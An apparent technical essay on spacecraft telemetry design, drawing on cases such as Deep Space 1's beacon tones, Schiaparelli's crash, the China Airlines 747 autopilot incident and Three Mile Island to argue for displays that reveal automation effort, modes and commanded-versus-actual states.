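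Readings from before an anomaly are easy to store in modern memory but slow to send. Ten minutes of the full set fill only 2.4 megabytes but would take more than five and a half days to send at 40 bit/s. One minute of the 24 critical measurements, sampled every second, would take less than ten minutes. Controllers should therefore be able to request selected parameters over a chosen period. The stored readings must also survive a computer restart, and a second anomaly must not overwrite the record of the first. SOHO, for example, entered safe mode three times in one night, and nobody displayed its three stored frames.

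### Events that fall between samples

If a fault lasts two seconds and the spacecraft samples the parameter every 16 seconds, there is a one-in-eight chance that a sample falls within the fault, assuming the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment in the sampling cycle. After five such faults, the chance of having caught at least one is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49 percent. If the fault recurs in step with the sampling because the same clock drives both, the samples may catch it every time or never.

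Slow sampling can also mislead controllers. MAVEN was spinning at roughly 2.7 revolutions per minute when NASA lost it in December 2025, according to *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*. At that speed, a spacecraft turns 324 degrees in 20 seconds. With one reading every 20 seconds, the direction of the Sun around the spin axis would appear to move back 36 degrees each time, and a controller could mistake the fast spin for one nine times slower in the opposite direction. A working gyro avoids this problem because it measures the spin rate directly.

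Controllers can detect short events without receiving every sample. The spacecraft's computer can sample a sensor once a second and send only the highest and lowest values since the last frame, so each frame carries two values for that sensor instead of sixteen. Results from Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe launched in October 1998, support this approach. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues report in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* that onboard software checked readings once a second, much more often than the ground received them, and detected events that the ground normally missed. The probe's separate fault-protection software recorded the extreme values of the same sensors, and those values confirmed that the events were real.

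For switches and warning signals, the computer can set a flag that stays on until the ground has received it. The flag should be used only for reporting, because software that acts on it may treat an old signal as current, as Mars Polar Lander's software probably did.

### How the delays add up

Sampling is usually a small part of the time it takes to detect a fault. The table below uses the 20-second emergency frame, a spacecraft 200 million kilometres away, and a controller who looks at the relevant value every ten minutes. The five seconds for ground processing are an assumption.

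| Stage | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sample | 10 s | 20 s |
| Sending the frame | 20 s | 20 s |
| Travel at the speed of light | 667 s | 667 s |
| Unpacking and display | 5 s | 5 s |
| Waiting for the controller to look | 300 s | 600 s |
| Total | 1,002 s, about 17 minutes | 1,312 s, about 22 minutes |

Even a command sent at once takes another 11 minutes to arrive, so it reaches the spacecraft on average 28 minutes after the fault. Sampling every second would shorten this by less than ten seconds. An alarm that drew the controller's attention immediately would save five minutes. If a hazard can destroy the spacecraft before a command from the ground could arrive, the protective action has to happen on board, and telemetry can only help people check that it worked.

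Gaps between contacts can matter more than everything in the table. Deep Space 1 had an ion engine, which pushes very gently for months, and the spacecraft could go only a few weeks without thrust and still reach its target asteroid. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues warned in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations* that once the mission cut its contacts to one telemetry session a week, the engine could be off for up to a week before anyone knew. The concern was realistic, because on its first attempt to thrust the engine stopped by itself after about four and a half minutes, as Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (1999) report in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*.

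### Tones and summaries in place of full telemetry

Deep Space 1 tested a way to close such gaps without more telemetry sessions. The spacecraft assessed its own health and sent one of four radio tones. "Nominal" meant controllers needed no telemetry. "Interesting" meant they should make contact when convenient, for example after a device had reset itself. "Important" meant they should make contact within a certain time, perhaps because memory was nearly full. "Urgent" meant the spacecraft could not recover from a fault without help.

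JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* compares each tone to a single note on a musical instrument. Each message was a pair of signals 20, 25, 30 or 35 kilohertz above and below the carrier frequency. The receiver searched short stretches of the recording for matching pairs, corrected for frequency drift and added the results. It was meant to detect a signal far too weak to carry telemetry by listening for up to 1,000 seconds, which allowed smaller antennas to be used.

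The team tested the tones between January and April 1999 and detected most of those the probe transmitted, in one case within five minutes. On 24 March the tones appeared at the wrong frequencies because the predicted carrier frequency was off by 4.5 kilohertz, almost as much as the spacing between messages. In three tests in April, the software on board set the tone and an engineer on the ground identified it without knowing it in advance. All three tests used the 25-kilohertz tone, so they were not very demanding tests of whether the system could tell messages apart.

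The more serious limit is that the team never enabled the software that would have sent the "urgent" tone when the probe entered its protective standby mode. The experiment showed that a tone can reach the right people, but not that a spacecraft in real trouble would send the right tone.

When a tone called for contact, the spacecraft was to send a summary of events since the previous session. Sherwood and colleagues explain that storing all the data between sessions was impractical and that sending it after a fault would take too long. The spacecraft was to send an overall summary first, then detailed records of each reading that had left its limits, then snapshots of all parameters, and finally data that engineers had requested in advance. The team monitored 76 parameters this way, nearly half of them temperatures.

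The summaries caused more problems than the tones. When the team switched them on in February 1999, several parameters immediately registered as out of range because many of the limits were in engineering units and the data were in raw numbers. In March the team discovered that the flight software misread the upper half of some sensors' ranges as negative numbers, so some limits could not be set. Later, there were false alarms when temperatures fell below their limits as the probe moved away from the Sun, and when the probe made routine turns to take navigation pictures.

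Each detailed record also held only ten samples, taken two minutes apart, so a record of a short event could show little more than that it had happened. The team had chosen this spacing to keep one faulty sensor from filling the telemetry buffer. They planned to change to 20 samples six seconds apart and to limit how many records one parameter could generate. This is a better compromise because it protects the buffer by limiting repeated records rather than the detail in each one.

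DeCoste and colleagues recommend that future missions use the same tests for the summaries as for fault protection. On Deep Space 1, a software redesign had separated the two, and the summary software could not use one sensor's reading to judge another's, as the fault protection software did. Sharing the tests would make the reports more relevant, but any fault the protection software missed would also be missing from the summary, so the snapshots of all parameters would still be necessary.

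New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto and beyond, put a simpler version into regular service. According to SpaceNews, it sends a "green" tone if all is well or a "red" one if it needs help, and was the first mission to use such a system operationally. NASA (2026) reported that the probe woke in June 2026 from a 321-day hibernation, during which every weekly status report was green. The spacecraft was indeed healthy, and its controllers had followed it for most of a year through roughly 46 yes-or-no reports, each nearly nine hours old on arrival. This record is good evidence against frequent false alarms but little evidence about missed faults, since there was apparently no fault to miss. During a hibernation in 2017, the probe also sent health data about once a month, which is a sensible way to check whether the tone is reliable.

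A green tone means only that the onboard software has detected no problem. Mars Climate Orbiter would probably have sent one all the way to Mars, because the error was in ground software. Silence is even harder to interpret. On Deep Space 1, a missing tone could mean that the beacon was off, that the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or that a fault had prevented transmission. A mission that relies on tones should send them on a fixed schedule, treat a missing one as a possible emergency, and reserve antenna time to investigate.

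The options compare as follows for the spacecraft with 2,000 parameters:

| Option | Amount of data | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous telemetry | 2.8 gigabits a day | Landings, engine burns, diagnosis | Most of it shows normal operation |
| Stored data from before an anomaly | 23 kilobits for 24 measurements over one minute | Finding the cause | Useless if contact never returns |
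| Event reports | 320 bits for 20 samples of one parameter | Short or rare events | The software must recognise the event |
| Snapshots of everything every 15 minutes | 3.1 megabits a day | Slow trends, unforeseen faults | Short events fall between them |
| Tones | One or two bits per contact | Long, quiet journeys | No help with diagnosis |

Most missions need a combination that changes with the phase of flight, but a fault report must always be impossible to mistake for ordinary data. Leveson notes that this confusion occurred in the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A guidance unit that had shut down put an error message where the main computer expected flight data, and the computer used the message to steer the rocket.

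### What landers sent on the way down

Mars Polar Lander sent nothing during its descent in December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. Investigators had to work from the design and ground tests, so a false touchdown signal remains only the most likely explanation for the loss. If the lander had transmitted a few bits giving the state of its three leg sensors and its estimated altitude, investigators could have seen whether the software had registered a landing while the lander was still in the air. JPL's review of the loss accepted that leaving out descent telemetry made sense for a single project on a tight budget, but not for a programme that intended to keep landing on Mars.

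NASA's next landers, the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, did transmit during their descents in January 2004. They sent Earth a series of ten-second tones, each at one of 256 possible frequencies. Each tone carried eight bits, enough to confirm an event such as the opening of the parachute. The rovers also sent more detailed data to an orbiter passing overhead. Both landed safely, so engineers did not need the data to explain a crash.

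ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on 19 October 2016, and the cause resembled the one suspected for Mars Polar Lander. ESA's inquiry reconstructed the sequence from data the lander had sent to its mothership during the descent. Shortly after the parachute opened, the unit that measured rotation reached the top of its range and stayed there for about a second, longer than the designers had expected. The navigation software treated the maximum reading as real, which built up a large error in its estimate of the lander's orientation. When it combined this estimate with good radar data, it calculated that the lander was below ground. The lander then released its parachute, fired its braking engines for a few seconds and switched on its surface equipment, all at a height of about 3.7 kilometres.

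Engineers then fed the same false reading into a simulation of the control system and reproduced the behaviour. The inquiry could therefore criticise specific faults, such as how the software handled a sensor at its limit and how the lander's swing under its parachute had been modelled. The data included both the sensor readings and what the software had computed from them. With the sensor readings alone, investigators would have seen a working radar and a brief peak in rotation, and had to guess how the two led to the parachute's release.

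Descent telemetry sometimes traces a failure to one instrument without revealing the underlying cause. When the Japanese company ispace lost its Resilience lander on the Moon in June 2025, the data showed that the laser rangefinder had begun to deliver valid altitudes too late for the lander to slow down. There were still several possible reasons why it responded late, but the engineers knew which part to redesign and test.

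Missing data also distort what engineers know about failures in general. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* cites a list of small-satellite failures in which a high proportion of entries are recorded only as "presumed mission failure". Published estimates of the share of space failures caused by software range from 3 to 33 percent. Different definitions account for part of that range, but engineers also cannot classify failures that left no evidence.

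### Recovering a cause from fragments

In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending a repeating pattern of ones and zeros instead of telemetry. The radio worked and the probe still obeyed commands, which suggested a fault in the computer that packages the data for transmission. In March 2024, engineers sent a command that prompted this computer to try different parts of its software. The reply was not in the normal format, but an engineer at NASA's antenna network decoded it and found it contained the computer's entire memory.

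The team compared this with a copy of the memory from before the fault and found that about 3 percent was corrupted. They traced the corruption to a single failed chip. No free space in the memory was large enough for the affected code, so the engineers divided it into pieces, stored them in different places and corrected the references between them. On 20 April, they received readable data on the probe's health for the first time in five months. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* uses the case to warn against classifying failures too quickly, because what looked like a software fault came from hardware.

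Nobody had chosen a telemetry parameter to reveal this fault. The engineers succeeded because the probe could still transmit, they could read out its memory, and they had an old copy to compare it with. Teams planning long missions should keep such copies on the ground and update them after every change. In the November 2026 outage, only the carrier signal is reaching Earth, so the engineers have much less to work with.

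MAVEN's team had even less information. NASA (2025) stated that the last telemetry had arrived on 4 December, two days before the orbiter failed to reappear from behind Mars. The report that all systems were normal therefore did not cover the moments before the orbiter passed behind the planet. The passage should have lasted less than an hour, according to Ars Technica's *After 11 years at Mars, NASA's MAVEN spacecraft went out* (2026).

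An antenna's ordinary receiver has to lock on to a carrier close to the expected frequency, which is difficult if the signal is brief or has shifted. The fragment that revealed MAVEN's spin came instead from open-loop receivers, which record a band of radio frequencies for later analysis. The signal's frequency also suggested that the spacecraft's orbit had changed.

The fragment shows why MAVEN fell silent, but not what set it spinning. In June 2026 NASA expected the review board's final report later in the year. Any readings MAVEN stored during the passage can't be retrieved because its batteries are empty. Stored data help only if the spacecraft keeps working long enough to send them, so it should transmit its record of an anomaly as soon as it can, ahead of routine data. Recording the raw radio signal around every risky event is a cheap precaution because it needs no extra equipment on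 the spacecraft.

### When more telemetry is not worth its cost

Telemetry uses power that a spacecraft may need for something else. Deep Space 1 sent even its simple tones for only about half an hour at a time, because transmission reduced the power available for its engine. On the ground, every session occupies a large antenna that other missions also need. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that tones could replace half of the probe's weekly eight-hour sessions and all of its four-hour midweek checks. Antenna time per four-week period would fall from 48 hours to 18, and the cost from $29,198 to $10,950. These were projections for an extended mission, since the project had not relied on the tones during its main mission.

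Telemetry also takes up people's time. Sherwood and colleagues observed that engineers spent much of their time analysing data that mostly showed normal operation. DeCoste and colleagues advised against thinking of a tone as a small piece of telemetry, because it is then easy to argue for adding a little more, with no obvious place to stop.

The objection is convincing for long, quiet periods, when a fault develops slowly and a stored record will still be there next week, but weak for landings, engine burns and recoveries from safe mode. These events last minutes or hours, so reporting them in more detail takes little extra transmission, and Mars Polar Lander shows how much a team can lose by leaving it out. The argument about attention also applies more to displays than to transmission, because a parameter can be sent to the ground and archived until someone needs it, without adding to a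 crowded screen.

Hazard analysis provides the stopping point DeCoste and colleagues were looking for. A parameter should be in the live telemetry if it could change a decision before a stored copy would arrive, or if the stored copy might not survive. Otherwise the spacecraft can store it and include its highest and lowest values in the summary. Designers will get some of these choices wrong, so controllers need an easy way to revise them in flight. On Deep Space 1, changing one or two limits required resending the whole 15-kilobyte settings file, which could take several minutes over the weaker antenna. A short command to change the rate, priority or limits of a single parameter would have avoided this.

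## Making automation show what it is doing

Controllers may miss a fault even when the spacecraft sends down every relevant reading, because the onboard automation may be cancelling the fault's effects. As long as the control system keeps the antenna pointed at Earth, the pointing error looks the same whether the system is using little of its capacity or nearly all of it.

Norman (1989) examined faults of this kind in aircraft in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990. He argued that the problem was missing feedback rather than automation itself, at a time when many people blamed industrial accidents on "overautomation". Automation could then take over control from people, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a human colleague would. Norman thought designers should make it either simpler or more intelligent.

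Norman also argued that the feedback is missing because the equipment doesn't need it. An engineer can build an autopilot that keeps the wings level without displaying how much correction the autopilot is applying, so the display seems optional until something goes wrong.

### A 747 whose autopilot reached its limit

Norman's main example is a China Airlines flight of 19 February 1985. The details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and then stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate but could not use the rudder, which was the proper remedy.

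| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For more than two and a half minutes, the bank angle changed by only about 3 degrees while the wheel moved all the way to the autopilot's limit. Once the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

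An alert set to sound when the autopilot had turned the control wheel about 11.5 degrees, half its limit, would have sounded between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. An alert at 20 degrees of bank would have given him about 20 seconds of warning.

The captain knew that the engine had failed and was watching the airspeed fall, so Norman is only partly right to describe the crew as unaware of the developing problem. The captain did not know how much control the autopilot was using to keep the wings level. NTSB investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but they named the captain's distraction and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Under the procedure in his training manual, pilots who lost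 an engine were to use the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and then disconnect the autopilot.

### The first officer who comments on what he is doing

Norman also describes a case that ended better, taken from a 1987 report by the captain of a three-engined airliner. The second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance that had reached about 2,000 pounds.

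Norman then imagines a captain who hands control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the imbalance grew, the first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". He would not need to know the cause. The second officer didn't understand the fuel reading either, and his comment was enough to start the search that found the leak.

The comparison is a thought experiment, and a crash that Norman also describes shows how much it depends on the people involved. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The captain did not survive. He had been incapacitated before the crash and may already have died of a heart attack. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered calls and often flew low. He was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer.

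For Norman, this case shows that people can lack feedback without any automation, and that a human colleague may be as uninformative as an autopilot. United Airlines had tested the same situation in a simulator, with captains who pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Designers should therefore copy the remark about growing corrections, but not assume that human conversation in general is a reliable model.

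### How a working controller hides a growing fault

A feedback controller measures the error, the difference between the desired and actual states, and acts to reduce it. Many controllers keep increasing the correction while any error remains, so a slowly growing disturbance produces a slowly growing correction and almost no error.

Suppose a disturbance starts at zero and grows by 0.5 units a minute, and the automatic controller can supply at most 10 units of correction. After *t* minutes the disturbance is 0.5*t* units, so the controller can match it until minute 20. After that, 0.5*t* − 10 units remain uncorrected. If each uncorrected unit adds one degree of error per minute, the error at minute *t* is 0.25(*t* − 20)² degrees.

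| Minute | Disturbance | Control effort | Remaining margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Near 0° |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Near 0° |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Near 0° |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Near 0° |
| 24 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 4° |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25° |

An operator who sees only the error gets no warning before minute 20. If the alarm ignores errors below 4 degrees, the warning comes at minute 24. An alert at half the available effort warns the operator at minute 10, with ten minutes left to act.

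In general, an alert at a fraction *f* of the maximum effort *U* comes (1 − *f*)*U*/*r* minutes before the controller reaches its limit, where *r* is the growth rate of the disturbance. If the disturbance grew ten times faster, the same alert would leave one minute. Displaying the time remaining as well as the effort is therefore useful. At minute 10, the time remaining is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 minutes if growth stays steady. No effort display can give advance warning of a disturbance that exceeds the limit at once.

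If the spacecraft is 200 million kilometres away, the alert from minute 10 reaches Earth at minute 21, after the onboard controller has reached its limit, and an immediate reply arrives at minute 32. The spacecraft would therefore have to protect itself. If the disturbance grew by 0.5 units a day, however, ground controllers would have ten days to respond, and the delay would hardly matter.

The speed of a spacecraft's reaction wheels shows how hard its control system is working. Steady pressure from sunlight makes the wheels spin faster while the spacecraft still points correctly, until one reaches its top speed and can absorb no more momentum. On Mars Climate Orbiter, frequent thruster firings to slow the wheels were a sign of this effort. Control effort can also expose a broken sensor. When thrusters fire repeatedly and the measured rotation stays at zero, as happened on SOHO, either the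 thrusters or the sensor is not working.

Ice on an aircraft creates the same problem as the failed engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's policy *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2022), first proposed in 1999, describes how ice gradually makes the controls less effective while the autopilot compensates. When the autopilot can no longer compensate, it disconnects, and the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of balance, close to stalling and harder to control than normal. The policy calls for an earlier alert.

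Several commenters objected that an alert could make matters worse if it kept a faulty autopilot engaged while the crew responded, and that some of the proposed alert conditions occur in normal flight and so could cause frequent false alarms. The FAA agreed that a failure requiring immediate disconnection should still disconnect the autopilot without a preceding alert, and that designers had to avoid nuisance alerts. Later guidance in a Department of Transportation (2013) document still calls for a caution or warning about any condition that could demand exceptional skill from a pilot who takes over from the autopilot.

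### What to put on the display

Norman thought in 1989 that nobody knew how to build automation that could recognise and report every kind of unusual compensation. He also thought that any competent programmer could handle a specific case, such as a control wheel that turns further and further. A spacecraft team can do much with specific cases, because it knows which control loops the spacecraft has and what limits each one. For every loop, the display should cover five things:

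| What to show | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and remaining margin | Wheel at 70 percent of top speed, rising 3 points a day, ten days left | A disturbance that the automation is cancelling |
| Commanded and actual state | Close command received, valve still open | Equipment that did not obey |
| Current mode | Safe mode, using gyro A for roll | Automation that will respond differently from usual |
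| Who or what changed the mode, when and why | Fault protection, 04:38:46, Sun-pointing error | A protective reaction that looks like a planned step |
| What comes next | Thrusters will fire in 40 seconds | An unwanted action while there is time to stop it |

The examples for mode and cause show what SOHO's controllers might have seen after the spacecraft entered safe mode for the third time. These five items are useful even for automation as simple as a thermostat. For autonomous systems that choose their own plans, operators may also need to see the reasons for a choice.

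Displaying the autopilot's effort alone would not have helped in a 1991 incident that the FAA policy describes. A fault in an airliner's autopilot probably rolled the aircraft so slowly that the pilots could not feel it, and the aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. Because the autopilot itself was causing the roll, a comparison of the actual bank angle with the intended one would have been a better warning. *SE032*, an aviation safety recommendation on autopilot design, calls for such an alert when an aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands.

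### A light that showed a command

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident is the standard example of a display that shows the commanded state instead of the actual one. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant opened correctly when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

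According to BTW Media, the leak continued for about two hours and 22 minutes before operators stopped it by closing another valve. During that time, the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the reactor building, water was collecting in the sump, and coolant pressure was falling. The operators could in principle have inferred from these readings that the valve was open, but the light gave them a reason to think it was closed, much as gyro A's steady zero reassured SOHO's controllers. The light was only part of the explanation, because the commission also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

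After the ground sends a command to close a valve, the spacecraft must receive it, the actuator must have power, the valve must move, and the flow must stop. Any of these can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded. A display should report only what its input signal confirms, so a light that depends only on the command should be labeled "close command sent", not "closed". A position sensor on the valve is better evidence, but it can stick. A downstream flow or temperature reading can help check whether the flow has stopped without relying on the position sensor.

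Ground controllers will see commanded and actual states disagree for a while even when everything works, because the command and its confirmation take time to travel. The display can show a command as "pending" until the earliest time confirmation could arrive, plus an allowance for sampling and processing, and as "overdue" after that. If it marked every disagreement as a fault, controllers would soon learn to ignore the mark. Each telemetry value should also carry its measurement time, because a valve that reads "open" may have closed since.

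### When pilots lose track of the mode

Modes create another kind of error, where a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the automation is in another. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would notice such a mismatch. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a mode that controls the rate of descent instead, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the twelve did not detect this before the aircraft had deviated significantly from its path, although monitoring the approach was part of their task.

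Automation can also change its own mode, for example when it reaches a target altitude or when a protective limit takes effect. Sarter and Woods, in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, studied how well pilots could follow such changes. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had used the aircraft's automation on regular flights, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built specific difficulties into the flight and asked questions during its quiet phases.

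Most pilots managed the routine tasks, but many had trouble with unusual ones:

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with automatic throttles on | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the throttles, which could have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
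| Engage a mode after entering new targets | 5 of the 6 trainees and 2 of the 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once |

Pilots may have forgotten to engage modes because they typed the targets on one panel and pressed the button to engage the mode on another. The results also support showing what the automation will do next. Eight pilots selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. A message that the aircraft would hold its present altitude could have warned them.

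When the radio signal for the descent path failed, its indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault. On a spacecraft display, a value that stops updating should stay on the screen but change visibly, for example to a crossed-out number with its age.

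Sarter and Woods cannot show how much of the trouble came from the display, because all the pilots used the same one. For the aborted takeoff, they also asked pilots to describe what they would do, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might remember it when they feel the throttles move. Many pilots had gaps in their knowledge, and one remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others knew the facts but could not apply them in flight. Poor feedback may have contributed to both problems, because pilots who cannot see what the automation did have little chance to correct a wrong mental model.

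### The hardest work with the least practice

Even with better feedback, the operator still has a difficult job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they could not work out how to automate. An operator in a highly automated plant therefore intervenes rarely, usually when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed. Bainbridge argued that such an operator needs more skill than average but gets less practice, so an experienced operator may in effect become an inexperienced one.

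An operator who suddenly takes over from automation also knows little about the current situation, because they have had no time to prepare. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Trends over the previous hours can help a spacecraft controller catch up, but reading them takes time.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic audible alarm has to do the basic monitoring, though somebody must then notice if the alarm fails.

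Six years before Norman's paper, Bainbridge also described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor unusual movements of the variables it controls, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Norman and Bainbridge agree on this but differ on how much a display can achieve. Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch even a well-designed screen if the automation almost never failed.

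### Complacency, vigilance and lost skill

Norman concedes that none of the crews he describes technically lacked information. Both autopilots turned the wheel in front of the pilots, and the Cape Cod first officer could have seen that the aircraft was descending too steeply and too fast. Making a value available is therefore not enough. But this also makes his argument harder to test, since anyone can call feedback inadequate after an operator has missed it. To show that feedback was the cause, researchers have to improve it and find that similar people doing the same task detect more faults.

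Operators may miss or mishandle faults for three reasons other than poor feedback. Complacent operators trust the automation and check it too rarely. Operators with failing vigilance try to watch but lose concentration. Operators who have lost skill may notice a fault but handle it badly. A new display may do little to help any of these operators.

Norman's best evidence against complacency as the explanation is an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the real incident. Knowing what to look for did not help him, because he was busy with other cockpit work and the wheel was not conspicuous. The trial involved only one crew, so it can only suggest that the cue was too weak.

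The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment were actively monitoring an approach, so hours of boredom probably do not explain their misses. The misses show a serious weakness in detection, but the experiment does not establish whether a clearer mode display would have corrected it.

Wickens and Kessel came closer to comparing the explanations. Strauch's later review *Ironies of Automation*, named after Bainbridge's paper, reports their finding that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. Norman could attribute this to the better feedback people got from making every correction themselves, while Bainbridge could say that the work kept them attentive. Both the feedback and the work differed between the two conditions, so the finding supports keeping people involved but doesn't show why it helps. An experiment to separate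 the causes would compare displays with and without control effort, and independently vary how long people had been watching and how reliable the automation had been.

The flight recorder makes it possible to separate the stages of the 747 accident. While the autopilot held the wings nearly level, the bank angle gave the captain no warning, which fits Norman's account. Then the aircraft rolled to 64 degrees in less than a minute, and he missed that too, although the instrument showing the bank was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. He was busy, so boredom does not explain the miss, and the investigators found no sign that monotony or fatigue had impaired him. By this stage he had good feedback but was not looking at it, so a sound might have alerted him where another visual indicator would not.

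The captain's skill mattered in the last stage. He had never had an engine fail in flight, although he had practised for it in a simulator, and his airline did not train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. After he took control he became disoriented in cloud, and his actions probably made the situation worse. An earlier alert would have helped mainly by letting him take over while the aircraft was still easy to fly.

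Norman later gave complacency more weight. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about partly automated cars, he described his earlier paper as a warning that people learn to expect automation to work and are then surprised when it fails. He still wanted automation to inform the driver when it was nearing its limits, but warned that too many signals are worse than too few. He also wanted people to keep making high-level decisions so that they stay involved.

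One commenter on the FAA's policy feared that alerts could cause complacency, because pilots who expect a warning may monitor less. The FAA replied that alerts add to a crew's vigilance rather than replace it, and that existing alerts, such as those for approaching terrain, had improved safety. That is a reasonable argument for having the alert, but it does not show that pilots still monitor as carefully. Teams that install an effort alert should assume that people will come to rely on it, and should test it regularly.

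A healthy safe mode can give spacecraft controllers time to think, which is an advantage over pilots. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and safe mode is the nearest equivalent for a spacecraft, which cannot just stop. Safe mode makes fast reactions less important and diagnosis more important. Bainbridge also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Controllers cannot practise recoveries on a working spacecraft without risk, so they need the simulator.

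No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised training in general strategies instead of fixed responses. In a rehearsal, an instructor might give the team a stopped gyro, a healthy one and a normal-looking display, without telling them which gyro has failed. The instructor can then see whether anyone compares the readings with the thruster firings before switching something off.

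## Arranging telemetry on the screen so that faults can be seen

When the right readings reach the control room, someone still has to find them among thousands of others and work out what they mean together. Hughes and Luczak describe in *The Generic Spacecraft Analyst Assistant (GenSAA)* how NASA's analysts watched live data for combinations of values and trends that might indicate a problem. As satellites became more complex and sent data faster, the analysts were quickly approaching "information saturation".

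Combinations of parameters are harder to monitor than single parameters. Software can check each of 2,000 parameters against its own limits, but they form 1,999,000 pairs (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), and nobody can compare them all. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which comparisons a controller should be able to make at a glance.

Controllers also lose time looking for the right page. Mitchell's *Model-Based Displays for Satellite Ground Control* describes a conventional NASA-style workstation with more than 150 pages. At five seconds per page, a controller would need more than twelve minutes to see them all. *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2002) treats retrieving information as a secondary task that nuclear plant operators perform in addition to monitoring and control.

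### The same power readings arranged in four ways

Suppose a satellite circles the Earth every 96 minutes and spends 60 of them in sunlight and 36 in shadow. In sunlight its solar panels supply 16 amperes, of which the equipment uses 10 and the battery takes 6. In shadow the battery supplies the equipment's 10 amperes. The battery holds 40 ampere-hours, so it gains 15 percent of its capacity in sunlight and loses the same amount in shadow. Its charge moves between 80 and 95 percent.

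As the satellite enters the shadow, a damaged cable begins to draw 2 amperes that no meter measures. The battery now loses 18 percent of its capacity in each shadow and regains only 10 percent in sunlight. Halfway through the next sunlit period, 66 minutes after the fault began, the readings are as follows:

| Reading | Value | Limits | Expected value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel current | 16 A | 12 to 20 A | 16 A | 0 |
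| Equipment current | 10 A | 7 to 14 A | 10 A | 0 |
| Battery charging current | 4 A | 0 to 8 A | 6 A | −2 A |
| Battery charge | 82% | Above 60% | 87.5% | −5.5 points |

A conventional display might show only the values, with the panels on one page and the battery on another. Every value stays within its limits until the charge falls below 60 percent during the fourth pass through shadow, about five hours and ten minutes after the fault began.

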